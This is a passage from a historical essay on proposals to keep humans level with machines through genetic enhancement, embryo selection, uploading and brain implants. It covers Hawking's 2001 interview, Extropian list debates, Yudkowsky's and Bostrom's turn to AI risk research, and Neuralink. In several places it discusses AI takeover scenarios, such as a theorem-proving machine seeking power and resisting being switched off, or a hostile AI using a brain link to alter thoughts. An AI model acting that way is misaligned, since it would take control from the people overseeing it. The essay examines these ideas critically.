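| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Amodei, 2026 | Training runs that the government judges too risky; using a much stronger model to help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. He opposes a general pause |

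A ban on training the most powerful AI would be easier to check than Joy expected. He thought the dangerous technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, but the leading models of 2026 come from huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips, much as they track uranium. But anyone who has a finished model can copy it, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, and in this respect their proposal is the closest to Joy's. Any ban would still face Vinge's objection that whoever cheats gains an advantage.

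The industry's attitude has changed more since 2000 than the argument has. Joy found little concern among his colleagues then, but in 2026 employees and heads of leading AI companies were asking for ways to slow down.

Unlike Joy's relinquishment, the newer proposals would leave research on human enhancement legal. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent, so that they could work out how to build safe machines. His plan depends on a halt being possible, whereas Vinge and Warwick had turned to enhancement because they thought nobody could stop the development of intelligent machines.

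## Stephen Hawking's interview on genes, brain links and computers, 2001

Seventeen months after Joy's essay, the much more famous Stephen Hawking brought the enhancement argument to newspapers around the world. Hawking held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and had written the best-selling *A Brief History of Time*. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. On 1 September 2001, the German news magazine *Focus* released an interview with him, which it printed with the introduction to his new book, *The Universe in a Nutshell*. Newspapers reported that he wanted people to alter their DNA to stop machines from taking over. Two weeks later, a website published a statement in which he called genetic change slow and direct links between brains and computers urgent.

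### What the newspapers printed

Hawking had mentioned a new species that would one day succeed mankind. *Focus* asked him whether this was more likely to be robots with a superior artificial intelligence or a human "super race" produced by genetic engineering.

The Associated Press report *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (2001) begins with Hawking's case for genetic improvement, which he concedes would take a long time. He says "we should follow this road" to keep biological systems superior to electronic ones. He then warns that computers double their performance every 18 months and could take over the world. After this warning, he calls for a direct connection between brain and computer as quickly as possible, so that artificial brains contribute to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

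The British Sunday papers followed the same order. In The Observer, *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001) mentioned brain links lower down. It also mistakenly had computers doubling their performance "every month", which would make them about 10⁶⁵ times as powerful in 18 years. The Independent on Sunday announced in its headline that it was time for "GM people". In the article, *Hawking*, Carrell (2001) presented brain links as an alternative that would keep computers as tools under human control. Jeremy Rees of the New Zealand Herald reported both remedies and compared the future Hawking feared to the *Terminator* films. The remark on brain links came near the end of the agency's text, where editors usually cut, and it is missing from the shortened version in Hinduism Today (2001).

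IT World Canada's *Stephen Hawking* came closer to what Hawking later said he had meant. It explains that genetic change is slow because people must wait about 18 years to see its effects. It also mentions the need to keep biological systems superior just before it mentions the brain interface, whereas the Associated Press linked that aim to genetic engineering.

### The correction

On 14 September Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's website, sent a correction to the Extropians' email list. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, explained that the site had asked Hawking for his original comments in English. In them he says that genetic engineering will improve the human race, but slowly, because it needs 18 years, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He sees a real danger that computers will become intelligent and take over, so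 "we urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain". Angelica thought some of his meaning had been lost in translation from English to German and back.

She was right about the emphasis. Nearly every report began with genes, and most left out the 18-year wait, which was Hawking's reason for looking to something faster. But mistranslation explains less than she suggested, because the remark on brain links survived translation and the Associated Press carried it on the first day. Two Extropians who had the AP text still disagreed about what Hawking wanted. Tim Maroney thought he was advocating hybrids of humans and machines, while J. R. Molloy thought he "evidently advocated genetic engineering more".

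Hawking's English statement also lacks the sentence about following the road of genetic engineering. A translator is unlikely to have invented it, because Hawking had said something very similar in his 1998 White House lecture, *Science in the Next Millennium*, where he argued that the human race needs to become more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". *Focus* may have taken the line from his other writings, or Hawking may have left it out of the version he supplied afterwards. In the lecture he had added that he was "not advocating human genetic engineering as a good thing" and only expected it to happen. The newspapers had therefore turned a forecast into a recommendation, although the sentence they quoted gave them some excuse.

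In October the Daily Telegraph published *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), an interview by its science editor. Hawking gave the same answer almost word for word, including the urgent need for brain links. He evidently stood by the statement, but he may have reused the text, so the interview does not establish what he first sent to *Focus*.

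### Twelve doublings in a generation

Hawking's two figures give a simple measure of the problem. Eighteen years is 216 months, and 216 divided by 18 is 12. While the first genetically improved children grow up, computers double 12 times:

2¹² = 4,096

By the time a second generation of improved children has grown up, computing power has doubled 24 times, making computers about 17 million times as powerful as at the start. Even if computing power doubled only every two years, computers would still become 512 times as powerful in a single generation.

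These numbers describe hardware, and faster hardware may add little to what a program can do. If a program plans by trying every combination of a series of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the number of combinations. After 12 doublings in speed, the program can consider only 12 more choices in the same time. Other methods gain much more from faster hardware, as neural networks later did, so the gain depends on the method.

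Hawking knew that speed alone would not make computers intelligent. In the 1998 lecture he said that they showed "no sign of intelligence" and were less complex than an earthworm's brain. He expected Moore's law to continue until computers were about as complex as a human brain. He argued that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can do the same for computers. His argument is a good reason to think intelligent machines are possible, but not that they will arrive as soon as the circuits are complicated enough.

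His proposal to increase the complexity of human DNA has the same problem. In the lecture he measured DNA's complexity by how much information it contains. But an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, so adding DNA would not by itself make anyone more intelligent.

### Kurzweil and the critics

Kurzweil replied within days in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), and according to Angelica's message of 4 September he was also due to answer Hawking on CNN that evening. He agreed with Hawking about how fast machines were improving but called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". He expected machines to have surpassed human intelligence by the time the first improved generation grew up. He thought gene therapy for adults, which would avoid that wait, would fail too because neurons are much slower than electronic circuits, as Moravec had argued in *Mind Children*.

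Kurzweil welcomed the proposal for brain links. He favored nanobots, microscopic robots that would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with neurons in many places at once. Yet he expected these to keep people level with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. By then, he thought, the biological part of a combined mind would be trivial. On this view, brain links would also fall behind AI, though later than genetic enhancement. Kurzweil could accept that because, unlike Hawking, he did not see strong AI as a fate to avoid. Hawking did not explain why connecting a computer to the brain would stop it from opposing people.

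Molloy also thought that genes could not keep up with computers, and was sad to see "another great brain" succumb to "the myth of the monstrous machine". Opponents of human genetic modification agreed that it would not keep people ahead. Sue Mayer of the policy group GeneWatch told Paton Walsh that it was "naive to think that genetic engineering will help us stay ahead of computers". She also accused Hawking of taking the debate about genetic engineering in the wrong direction.

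Campaigners had been annoyed with Hawking since January, when he told an audience in Mumbai that human genetic engineering would happen "whether we want it or not". GM Watch's *Hawking wants GM humans* (2001) said this showed contempt for the role of civil society in such decisions. In September the group passed on a newspaper column about science and society, Wakeford's *Bring science down to earth* (2001), and remarked that it did not know which planet Hawking came from. The campaigners had a point about inevitability. Hawking had argued in 1998 that only a totalitarian world order could stop everyone everywhere from designing improved humans. But keeping up with machines would require raising the abilities of humanity as a whole, and a few illegal experiments would not do that.

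### What embryo selection could add

Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Hawking had said in an earlier lecture, reproduced in IEET's *Self-Designed Evolution*, that the genes for intelligence would be much harder to find than those for single-gene diseases. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can choose among embryos instead of rewriting genes. A clinic tests several embryos, scores each by adding up the estimated effects of its variants, and implants the one with the highest score.

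The standard starting point is Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). Their calculation assumes that genetic differences between siblings spread their IQs with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that the score captures those differences perfectly. The best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten, so choosing it adds

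1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

compared with choosing at random. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

Real scores capture only part of the genetic differences. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the limit at 9 points, assuming that common variants explain a third of the variation in test results. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit lower, based on comparisons between siblings. These avoid mistaking a variant for a beneficial one when it is merely common in families that can give their children a better education. On this evidence, the best possible score of this type would explain 14 per cent of the variation in IQ.

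The most accurate scores had nearly reached that limit by 2026. In tests on more than 4,600 pairs of British siblings, a commercial score had a standardised effect of 0.36 on the results of a short reasoning test. Correcting for the unreliability of a test that takes only a few minutes raises this to about 0.45. If siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as scores in the whole population, as genetic theory predicts when parents are not unusually similar, the gain from ten embryos is

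1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15 ≈ 7 points

| Estimate | Main assumption | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | The score captures all genetic differences between siblings | 11.5 IQ points |
| Gwern, upper limit | Common variants explain a third of the variation | 9 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, upper limit | The score explains 14 per cent, judged from siblings | 6 |
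| Commercial score, 2026 | Effect of 0.45 between siblings, after correction for test error | 7 |

The 7 points are consistent with the limit of 6, because the commercial score also gives about 6 without the correction for test error. But the company has kept its exact method secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the score.

A gain of 7 points would move an average child ahead of about 68 per cent of people. This gain can't be expressed as a multiple and compared with the 4,096-fold increase in computer speed, because IQ ranks people against one another and shares no unit with computer speed. But the child would still be well within the normal human range, so a machine that surpassed the best human minds would also surpass this child.

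Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60 per cent, and even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for most patients. The evidence is also indirect, since nobody can raise the same embryo twice to see what selection changed. *PEStimate*, a paper on predicting disease risk in embryos, reports that professional societies and clinicians have criticised such screening partly because its predictions cannot be tested by experiment. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, the screening is not standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready. Companies sell it anyway, and an opinion article in Live Science (2026) called the lack of regulation troubling.

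Embryo selection might still help indirectly. If every child gained 7 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. Some of them might work out how to make machines safe, as Yudkowsky hopes, but children conceived at the end of 2026 will not turn 18 until 2045.

A more powerful method, iterated embryo selection, would repeat the selection over many generations in the laboratory. Technicians would derive eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes possible gains of several standard deviations in a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up, and identifies the difficulty of making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom also thought such techniques could make the effects much larger. However, the method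 shortens only the breeding, so the resulting child would still need Hawking's 18 years to grow up.

### Hawking's later warnings

In December 2014 Hawking repeated his comparison of 18 years with 18 months. In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he adds that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The newspaper reports no call for brain links, but it says he wanted colonies on other planets so that a disaster on Earth would not end the human race. Colonies might protect people from a plague or a nuclear war, but intelligent machines could follow them there, as Joy had pointed out.

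Hawking was also presenting a new communication system that let him speak and write twice as fast, partly by predicting his next words. The system was a good example of an artificial brain contributing to a human one. By his figures, computers achieve the same doubling every 18 months.

That month he also told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he describes a machine that would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", which is Good's intelligence explosion. In 2015 he predicted that computers would overtake humans within 100 years and said people must make sure the machines have "goals aligned with ours", as quoted in *Stephen Hawking on A.I.* In 2001 he had wanted to connect people to the machines, but by 2015 he was publicly giving Good's answer of 1959.

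Hawking returned to genetic engineering in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018 after his death that March. He writes that laws will probably forbid it, but that some people will be unable to resist improving their memory, health and length of life. BioEdge's *Stephen Hawking, transhumanist* quotes his prediction that unimproved humans will be unable to compete with the resulting "superhumans" and will presumably "die out, or become unimportant". In this account, the improved people displace the others, much as he had feared that computers would.

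Journalists again disagreed about whether he approved. Stanley-Becker's *Stephen Hawking feared race of 'superhumans' able to manipulate their own DNA* (2018) emphasised his worry that the wealthy would control the technology. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) called him "curiously enthusiastic" because he had written that there was no time to wait for Darwinian evolution to make people more intelligent.

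## The transhumanist mailing lists and the beginnings of AI risk research

The Extropians who disagreed about Hawking's interview had been arguing for years about how people should prepare for superior machines. Some members of their email list wanted to enhance people first, some wanted to upload them first, and others wanted to build a benevolent superintelligence straight away. Two participants, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, later did much to turn this dispute into a field of research on the dangers of AI. By then they had largely given up on enhancement as a direct defence.

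### The Extropian Principles

Max More wrote the Extropians' statement of values and revised it several times. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), by the early 1990s it had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Under self-transformation, More recommended "biological and neurological augmentation" as a form of self-improvement, and none of the five principles presents it as a defence against machines.

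Spontaneous order was the libertarian idea that people who deal freely with one another need little or no direction from a state. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) replaced it with support for an "open society" and the rule of law. The rule of law would matter to anyone who stayed unenhanced, since they would need the far more capable beings around them to respect it.

Hughes cites a poll of Extropians from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were male and more than half were under 30. On average, they expected the next event to radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, though 21 per cent expected no single event. Hughes thought that list members usually dismissed possible catastrophes as easy to remedy or worth the risk. He also thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. Each Extropian could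 hope to survive it by staying at the cutting edge of technology and becoming posthuman. This version of the enhancement argument offers protection only to the individuals who manage to enhance themselves.

### The Declaration and the FAQ

Bostrom wanted a broader and more academic movement. In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* (Bostrom, 1998), a message to the Extropians' list, he said the new association aimed to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline". That spring its members agreed on a statement of principles, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Twenty-two people wrote it, including Bostrom, More and a list member known as den Otter, who soon became Yudkowsky's chief opponent. The declaration claimed a moral right to use technology to extend one's own abilities. It also warned that it would be tragic if intelligent life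 died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies, but it did not name AI as a danger. It mentioned artificial intellects twice, once among the things whose limits technology might remove and once among the beings whose well-being it supported. The new version adopted in 2009 by the association's successor, Humanity+, made reducing existential risks an urgent priority.

The association's other founding document, the Transhumanist FAQ, addressed whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten unaugmented people. Bostrom (1998) posted a draft answer to the list in July. He hoped for tolerance and noted that humans live peacefully with cats and dogs, but conceded that our treatment of farm animals suggests "a much less appealing analogy". His better reason for hope was that people would build the superintelligences and become the posthumans, so they could influence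 what both would value. Aegis (1998), a feminist and disability rights activist who helped edit the FAQ, replied the same day that this part was especially important because it addressed people's fears of transhumanism. The FAQ had grown to more than 15,000 words by the time Bostrom presented the finished version in *The FAQ is completed!* (Bostrom, 1999).

The association revised the FAQ in 2003, and version 3.0 still contains the fuller answer from that revision. For ordinary enhancements, the answer relies on laws and institutions. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't, because a well-organised society can hold together despite many possible coalitions of this kind. Bostrom and his fellow authors also expected a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than two hostile species. This is convincing as long as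 the differences stay small. Tall people gain little power from their height, and they depend on short people for much of what they need. A being that thought a thousand times faster than everyone else would gain a lot of power from its speed and would not depend on others for much of what it needed.

The authors recognised this and separately discussed the case of someone who creates, or becomes, a being capable of taking over the planet. They wrote that such a being must have humane inclinations, and that a superintelligence should have "friendliness to humans as its top goal". They also wanted its builders to make a strong case, before running it, that doing so is safer than the alternatives. This adds a burden of proof to the answer Good gave in 1959. It also means that a person who wants to become superintelligent needs the same scrutiny as a machine.

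### Enhancing people first

Dan Clemmensen, a regular on the Extropians' list, expected the first superintelligence to be "a collaboration between one human and a computer". In May 1998, Clemmensen reasoned that such a partnership could rapidly improve its computer part and would probably take over the world before a second superintelligence appeared. It might then choose to "decouple from its human component", which would leave a machine in control even though the first superintelligence had included an enhanced person.

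Others were already building tools to help people think together. Goertzel describes the work of his friend Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko on collaborative filtering, software that recommends things to a person based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Chislenko saw it as a way for people to pass on what they had learned and so make one another more effective. He led a team at Firefly, which Microsoft later bought. Recommendation software now influences much of what people watch and read, but companies have mostly designed it to hold users' attention, and it probably hasn't made people more intelligent.

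Yudkowsky had also written about enhancement in his essay *Algernon's Law*, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* that becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines. He argued that any simple change that makes people much more intelligent should have a drawback, because otherwise evolution would probably have made it already. But some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors, such as needing more food, hardly matter now, so modest gains may still be available. The argument gives no reason to expect such a limit on machines, because their designers can start from scratch.

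### Robin Hanson's world of uploads

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that uploading might happen before anyone worked out how to build an intelligent machine, but he did not recommend it as a defence against machines. Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who could model small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, could copy a whole brain without knowing how it produces thought.

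The most important consequence was that uploads could multiply. Clemmensen did not see how uploads could be produced faster than "meat" humans, and in September 1996 Hanson answered on the list that "being digital, they are easily copied". In the essay he imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy's wages would cover the loan repayments on its hardware and the lowest standard of living she considers worth having. Her copies reason the same way, so if nobody stops them, they keep copying themselves until contract lawyers' wages fall to that minimum and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her.

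The people most willing to live on little would have the most copies, so their values would spread. Hanson therefore expected natural selection to become a powerful force in human history again. He calculated that an upload could have a body 7 mm tall and a brain that ran about 260 times as fast as ours on 16 watts.

Hanson expected that ordinary people would lose their jobs but could still grow rich, because total wealth would rise and anyone who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". He advised readers to diversify their investments and, if they did not want many copies of themselves, to accept leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper, which would let the first few uploads fill almost every job with fast copies of themselves. He also opposed segregating uploads from other people.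 Short people do not revolt against tall ones, he wrote, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and he wanted uploads to be equally well integrated.

In Hanson's future, people are still displaced, though by copies of human minds instead of machines, which may be a better outcome. The pensioners stay rich only if the uploads keep respecting their property. The uploads would have some reason to do so if they relied on the same laws among themselves. But at 260 times human speed, ten years for an ordinary investor would be 2,600 years for the uploads, and hardly any legal order has lasted that long. Hanson also expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, so the uploads would themselves face the problem of intelligent machines.

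### Den Otter against Yudkowsky

Den Otter wanted to upload people as a defence against superintelligence. In February 1999, he wrote that the most practical course would be to avoid creating AIs that could become superintelligent and "work on uploading instead". A month later he added that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost "until he can transcend himself". He trusted nobody else to go first, so he proposed that a group pool its money and brainpower and upload all its members at the same moment. But he also warned that even the most benevolent person could turn into a genocidal "Power", the list's word for a superintelligence. If that is true, both members and outsiders have good reason to fear anyone the group uploads.

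Yudkowsky, then 19, answered him at length that July. He thought nobody could upload a person faithfully and then upgrade them without help from a superintelligence, so the first uploads would be "suicide volunteers". In August den Otter replied that a procedure that worked on an ape would most likely work on a human. An ape that woke up and behaved normally would be good evidence that the scan worked, but it could not show whether a person's values would survive a millionfold upgrade.

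Yudkowsky gave den Otter at most a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload. He thought even an extreme pessimist would give AIs a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, so he concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. His own estimate of the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent was 50 per cent. Den Otter objected that thousands of people could upload together. He asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed him nine times out of ten, and wrote that the rational thing was to look for better odds.

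Yudkowsky replied that den Otter preferred the 1 per cent chance only because he thought he could increase it, whereas the 10 per cent chance of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute". This was the weakest point in Yudkowsky's case. If an AI's designers can influence whether it is benevolent, the 10 per cent is not fixed, and the obvious course is to improve those odds before building anything. Yudkowsky spent most of the next two decades trying to improve them.

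His other arguments have held up better. He wrote that human minds were too messy to tolerate major redesign, and that the risk of "destructive insanity" was far higher for an upgraded human than for a well-built AI. He would rather trust an AI than himself, even for purely selfish reasons. In November 1999, Yudkowsky credited den Otter with being the only one consistent enough to admit that opposing AIs' transcendence meant opposing everyone else's too. This is a serious challenge to the enhancement argument, and it applies to Warwick's cyborgs as much as to den Otter's uploads.

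### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had been in a hurry since 1996, when he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity* at 17. He supposed that computer speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and then asked what would happen once the researchers were themselves AIs running on those computers. Each doubling would halve the time needed for the next:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

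After four years the speed would be infinite, or at least as high as physics allowed. The calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, and Hanson's criticism of Vinge's runaway also applies to it. Yudkowsky wanted to reach this point as soon as possible because he expected a superintelligence to end death and suffering.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to create superintelligence and proposed an institution to pursue it. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. At that time the institute aimed to bring about superintelligence rather than warn against it. It planned to build what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a moderately intelligent program that could rewrite its own code to make itself steadily more intelligent.

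Yudkowsky's confidence rested on his belief that "altruism is the default state of intelligence," as he had told den Otter. By altruism he meant doing what is right, which he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself. Den Otter expected a superintelligence to seek total control because rivals would threaten its resources. Yudkowsky answered that seeking power makes rational sense only "in terms of a greater goal". This is correct, but it does not help his case, because more power is useful for almost any greater goal. A machine built only to prove theorems would still have a use for more computers and a reason to stop people from switching it off. Den Otter had imagined a selfish machine, but this argument does not require one, and later researchers made it central to the case that AI is dangerous.

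Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he treated benevolence as something designers must build in deliberately. In blog essays in 2008, he recalled that he had begun this work as a precaution, in case a superintelligence did not discover the right morality unaided. As he examined the precaution more closely, he came to doubt that a superintelligence would do so. He came to see it as a process that steers the world towards an outcome determined by its design, and most such outcomes do not include people. He concluded that if his early plans had succeeded, they could have killed everyone. The institute turned from building AI to studying how to make it safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

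Yudkowsky also explained why he did not expect enhancement to solve the problem in time. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he compared upgrading a human brain to turning a living bird into a Boeing 747 through small changes, each of which must leave it alive and reasonably comfortable. He argued that it would be easier to build the aircraft first. The comparison is much fairer to plans for radical upgrades than to modest ones. He later made enhancement part of his plan for a halt in AI development.

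Yudkowsky and Hanson continued their disagreement in a long 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, which the institute later published as a book. They argued about whether one small project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In the 1960s Engelbart's team had built computer tools to raise its own abilities, and used them to build better tools. The team invented much of modern computing, including the mouse, but never came close to overtaking the rest of the world. This is good evidence against a runaway in intelligence amplification, but weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, while a seed AI would rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking.

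### Bostrom and existential risk

Bostrom began with the forecast. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he published in 1998, he made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. For the computing power of the brain he used a range from Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second up to 10¹⁷. The FAQ derives the higher figure from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing about 100 times a second, and about 10 instructions for every signal that crosses a connection:

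10¹¹ × 10³ × 10² × 10 = 10¹⁷

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Bostrom expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. In a later postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. His work in 1998 still covered enhanced people. In a draft entry for the FAQ that August, he wrote that a superintelligence might run on "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry".

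In 2002 he published *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the renamed *Journal of Transhumanism*. He defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely way for humanity to come to a sudden end, and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely. As an example of the former, he imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Uploading had been proposed as an answer to intelligent machines, but he also listed the danger that an upload might keep improving itself, take over and impose its own preferences on everyone.

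A transhumanist who took this seriously had to reconsider the value of speed. According to the FAQ, about 150,000 people die every day, so a week's delay in life-extending technologies means a million more deaths. But some 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003, and cutting the chance of their extinction by one percentage point would save 63 million of them on average, as many as die in about 14 months. Even someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept a delay of up to 14 months for that reduction. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted the people who might live in future if humanity settled space. On that basis, the same reduction justified a delay of more than ten million years. Readers who give less weight to people who may never exist will reject that figure, but the 14-month figure is still a reason not to go as fast as possible.

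Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropians' list, joined him there. Bostrom (2009) wrote that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine the future of humanity "and whether we shall have one", citing Yudkowsky.

### The routes to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared five possible routes:

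| Route | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Hard to date, but machines have far greater ultimate potential than biological brains |
| Whole brain emulation (uploading) | Needs no theory of how intelligence works, but does need very advanced scanning and computing; unlikely to succeed soon |
| Biological enhancement | Feasible, especially by repeated genetic selection, but slow and limited by biology |
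| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to lead to superintelligence |
| Better networks and organisations | Can gradually make humanity as a whole more capable |

He doubted interfaces for several reasons. Implants carry a risk of infection and bleeding, and in one study he cited, people with electrodes in their brains for Parkinson's disease did worse than others on tests of verbal fluency and memory. A healthy person can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain uses a large area to make sense of them. Brains also lack a common format for storing ideas, so nobody can simply copy a thought from one person to another, as Warwick had hoped.

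Better surgery could reduce the medical risks, but it would not answer the most important objection, which is that more data does not make a person think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improve as well. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so an implant that improved them would have to replace the brain. Bostrom pointed out that such a device would be an artificial general intelligence.

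The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and Hughes had founded in 2004, published a review of the book. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" asked the reviewer, who thought that William Gibson's novels had long since replaced the division between people and robots with a subtler blend. This does not answer Bostrom's objection, though people may well live in closer combination with computers. It also does not solve the problem with Kurzweil's merger, which is that designers would largely determine what the combined being wants.

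Bostrom also returned to the question of whether to upload people first. Engineers trying to copy the brain might learn to imitate its methods before they could reproduce any particular person, and so build an AI that nobody fully understood. Even if uploads came first, humanity would still have to survive the later arrival of superintelligent AI, so it would face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

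AI risk researchers kept most of the enhancement argument's assumptions about machines. They accepted that machines might soon surpass people, that superior intelligence could bring decisive power, and that competition would make development hard to stop. But they no longer expected enhancement to keep people level with machines, and they put most of their effort into giving machines the right aims. They also stopped assuming that enhanced people would be safe.

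Enhancement kept a smaller role, as a way of producing better researchers. The FAQ had already listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing because they reduce other risks. Bostrom thought it would probably help, even though more intelligent people would also build dangerous machines sooner. He reasoned that engineers can make machines more capable by trial and error but may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Greater intelligence should therefore help more with safety, which requires foresight, than with building the machine.

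## Neuralink as an attempt to act on the argument, 2016 to 2026

Two years after Bostrom judged brain-computer interfaces unlikely to lead to superintelligence, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded Neuralink to build them. Warwick had worn an array in his arm for three months, on a budget of just over half a million pounds. Neuralink had raised $1.3 billion by mid-2025 and had put implants into the brains of more than 30 people by November 2026. Its results are therefore a much better test than Warwick's of whether interfaces can raise human ability as fast as machines improve.

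### Musk's reasons

Musk gave his reason at the Code Conference in June 2016. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan* quotes him as saying he didn't love the idea of being an AI's house cat, and that the best solution might be "to add an AI layer". The next year he told the blogger Tim Urban, for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, that people would either end up "left behind" and useless, like a pet, or find a way to merge with AI. He added that a house cat's life was a good outcome. In 2019 he said people would be left behind "even under a benign AI", according to *Wiring the Brain for AI*.

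Musk's wording is close to that of the earlier warnings. In 1995 Warwick had said that people would be left behind unless they clipped extra power on to their brains, and in 1997 he had imagined humans as pets. When Urban asked Musk why he had not gone into genetics, he answered that it was "just too slow", because a human takes twenty years to become an adult. Hawking had made the same point in 2001 with a figure of 18 years. These similarities do not show that Musk borrowed from either man, since anyone who compared the length of a childhood with Moore's law could reach the same conclusion.

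Unlike Hawking, Musk explained why a connection would stop computers from opposing people. He thought the problem was bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry each second. A person with a phone moves "two thumbs very slowly", so an AI would find people too slow to talk to and go its own way. The more separate it was, the more likely it would be to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he thought, the AI would feel like part of the person. It would relate to the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older part that produces hunger, fear and desire. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but still spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy.

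The comparison supports less than Musk needs it to. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. Their fast connection helps them cooperate, but it isn't the reason they do. An AI in a data centre does not depend on its user's survival in this way. A fast link also carries signals both ways. Urban warned that a hacker might use one to change a person's thoughts or vote without the person noticing, and a hostile AI could do the same. The link is therefore safe only if the AI already has the right aims, so it does not solve the problem Good raised in 1959.

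By 2024 Musk was claiming less for Neuralink. In Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk* he says that it may help with AI safety but is not "some panacea". He compares people to a plant that an AI would like to make happy but that isn't "saying a lot". This is a better argument, because an AI that wants to serve people needs to know what they want. But it assumes the AI's goodwill, and an AI could know what people need and still harm them.

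### How the implant works

In *The Merge*, a cover story for *Life*, Vance describes the first operation, on Noland Arbaugh in Phoenix on 28 January 2024. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The threads run to a device about the size of a quarter, which sends their signals wirelessly to a computer.

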